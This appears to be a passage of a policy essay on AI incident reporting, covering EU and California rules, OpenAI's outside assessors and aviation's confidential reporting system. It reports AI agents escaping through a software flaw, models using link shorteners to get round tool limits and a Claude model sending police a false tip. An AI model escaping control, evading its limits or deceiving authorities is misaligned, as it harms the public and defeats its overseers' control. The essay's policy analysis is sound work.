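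Even so, the European reports show that a regulator, unlike reputation, can require a company to disclose more than it volunteers. The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information about matters such as security and monitoring. It can fine a company that gives incomplete information. When two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, the company risked losing only some goodwill if it declined to answer.

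None of these rules settles when the reporting deadline should start to run. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Claude model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but Anthropic might have met a 15-day deadline that started when it discovered the incident. Such a deadline needs a second rule requiring companies to monitor their models.

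### OpenAI's promise to write its own rules

In September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment. It was meant to cover training, testing and public use, including cases that don't look like security incidents but reveal something about how models behave. OpenAI said it was working on the question with dozens of government agencies, according to SiliconANGLE.

The most important choice is the threshold for reporting incidents that did no damage. The wiki incident was one of these, and The Next Web identified them as the category with no clear reporting deadline. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Their description doesn't establish whether OpenAI had published its framework by then, but either way, OpenAI would make those decisions under a framework it writes and can revise.

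A company's own rules can still be useful. Once OpenAI had published a standard, it could no longer cite the lack of one, as it had over the wiki. In the model, a public promise raises K, because concealing a similar incident would also break the promise. But a promise is easier to change at short notice than a law. Several developers revised their pledges to pause, and a company can also change its threshold for what counts as an incident just when an embarrassing case comes up.

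### Outside assessors and their terms

If an outside examiner can read a company's logs, the public doesn't have to take the company's word for what is in them. In July OpenAI said it was using outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the Hugging Face attack. It also said METR and Redwood Research would publish their own assessment and the terms of their engagement. It made no such promise about CrowdStrike's findings.

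The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded much of what the public wanted to know. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity around the attack, although its staff had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did, but very little about what OpenAI knew and when.

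The terms of an outside examination can affect how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company made a serious mistake. An examiner with full access would miss a real mistake 10% of the time, and would report a clean result 95% of the time if there was no mistake. After a clean report, the reader's estimate should fall to 4%. If the terms keep the examiner from checking half of the places where the mistake could be, the examiner will miss it 55% of the time. A clean report should then lower the estimate only to 20%, even though the two reports might use the same words.

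Readers can make this adjustment only if they know the terms. METR and Redwood disclosed theirs, to their credit and to OpenAI's for allowing it. An assessor that could publish only what the company approved would be worth much less, since readers would see only the favourable reports.

OpenAI didn't mention payment in its July announcement. METR has said it took no payment from AI companies for earlier evaluations, though it accepted free access to their models and computing credits. CrowdStrike is a commercial firm and presumably charges its clients. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company for access and may not be invited back if it embarrasses the company.

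The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment doesn't show how much the change in payment alone mattered, because the researchers changed several things at once, and AI incidents are harder to recheck than factory emissions.

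SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required them every year. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but Mission Local reports that since the attack they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### What aviation's confidential system achieved

American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning that United gave its own.

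OpenAI's staff saw a near-miss of this kind in May, and other developers, which were running similar tests, had no way to learn of it.

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish them, took over the following year. It removes identifying details from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

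People in aviation have since sent in around two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It uses the reports to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about hazards. It is hard to say how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, simulators and collision-warning equipment also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. The reports also don't show how often a hazard occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The program's clearest achievement is that people with reason to hide their mistakes reported them in large numbers once someone other than the regulator received the reports.

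*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups advanced AI development with aviation and civilian nuclear power as sectors that could pose extreme risks to national security, and calls for compulsory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other fields and favours a mix of compulsory and voluntary reports, including reports from the public.

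Confidentiality would be hard to copy, though. Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so anyone who read an anonymous report about thousands of agents meeting on a disused wiki would soon start guessing which company it was. A pilot reports a personal mistake to protect a licence, while an AI company reporting its own would have to worry about customers and investors as well as the regulator. The closest equivalent would be a channel for individual engineers, but their reports could expose their employer, so they would need protection from it.

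Pilots also fly similar aircraft through the same airspace, so a warning from one is useful to others. Warnings are less certain to help AI developers, which build different models and keep their methods from each other, but they use some of the same software. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial tool for storing software packages that other companies also use. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, and a shared system for reporting near-misses could spread such warnings faster.

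### Secret, trivial and guarded reports

A report that only officials see does little to build public trust. If a state summary says that three of ten unnamed developers had a serious incident, a reader with no other information should think there is a 30% chance that any one of them did. The public couldn't credit a candid developer or blame a careless one. People would have to trust officials to act on the reports, but Pew found that even fewer Americans were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI than in the companies.

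Companies are more willing to report when their reports stay confidential. In the model, the ordinary company loses 10 by disclosing publicly and an average of 7.5 by concealing with a 50% chance of exposure, so it conceals. If it would lose only 3 by reporting privately, it reports. Keeping the report confidential only until the victim fixes the problem, then publishing it with the company's name, would weaken this incentive because the company would count the later publicity as part of its loss.

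Another objection is that a broad definition would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. According to Stan, Anthropic's October report included cases of models using free link shorteners to get round length limits in their tools. Under the federal definition, such a case would count as a control incident only if it were "significant". The agencies list severity scores among the areas that need more work.

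Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 are serious. If its staff correctly pick out 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will flag about 59 reports, only nine of them serious. A well-staffed office could manage that. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff this summer, according to The Next Web. A narrower definition of a reportable incident would reduce the number of reports, but it could also exclude incidents that look minor at first, such as the 27 June alert after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

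Aviation handles large numbers of safety reports by sorting them. At least two analysts read each report that pilots send to NASA, but only some reports get a full analysis. Accidents must be reported through a separate channel, so a flood of minor reports can't delay a crash investigation.

Legal exposure may be the hardest objection to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will therefore want its reports to be as vague as the law allows. The European code reduces this problem slightly because reporting an incident under it is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still use the facts in the report.

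Courts can't admit the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's own report on a plane crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case without the Board's conclusions about the cause.

By October, the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But by 12 November, its task force was advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the threat of action could discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). However, federal agencies can't promise leniency on behalf of private plaintiffs or the states, and California's attorney general is already investigating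 the Hugging Face attack.

Such relief works better if it goes only to companies that disclose their incidents. If it reduces the ordinary company's loss from disclosure from 10 to 6 and leaves the cover-up penalty at 5, the threshold for disclosing falls from 67% to 55%. But if agencies are also lenient with companies that hid their incidents, and the cover-up penalty falls to 3, the threshold returns to 67%. NASA's system avoids this by protecting only pilots who report.
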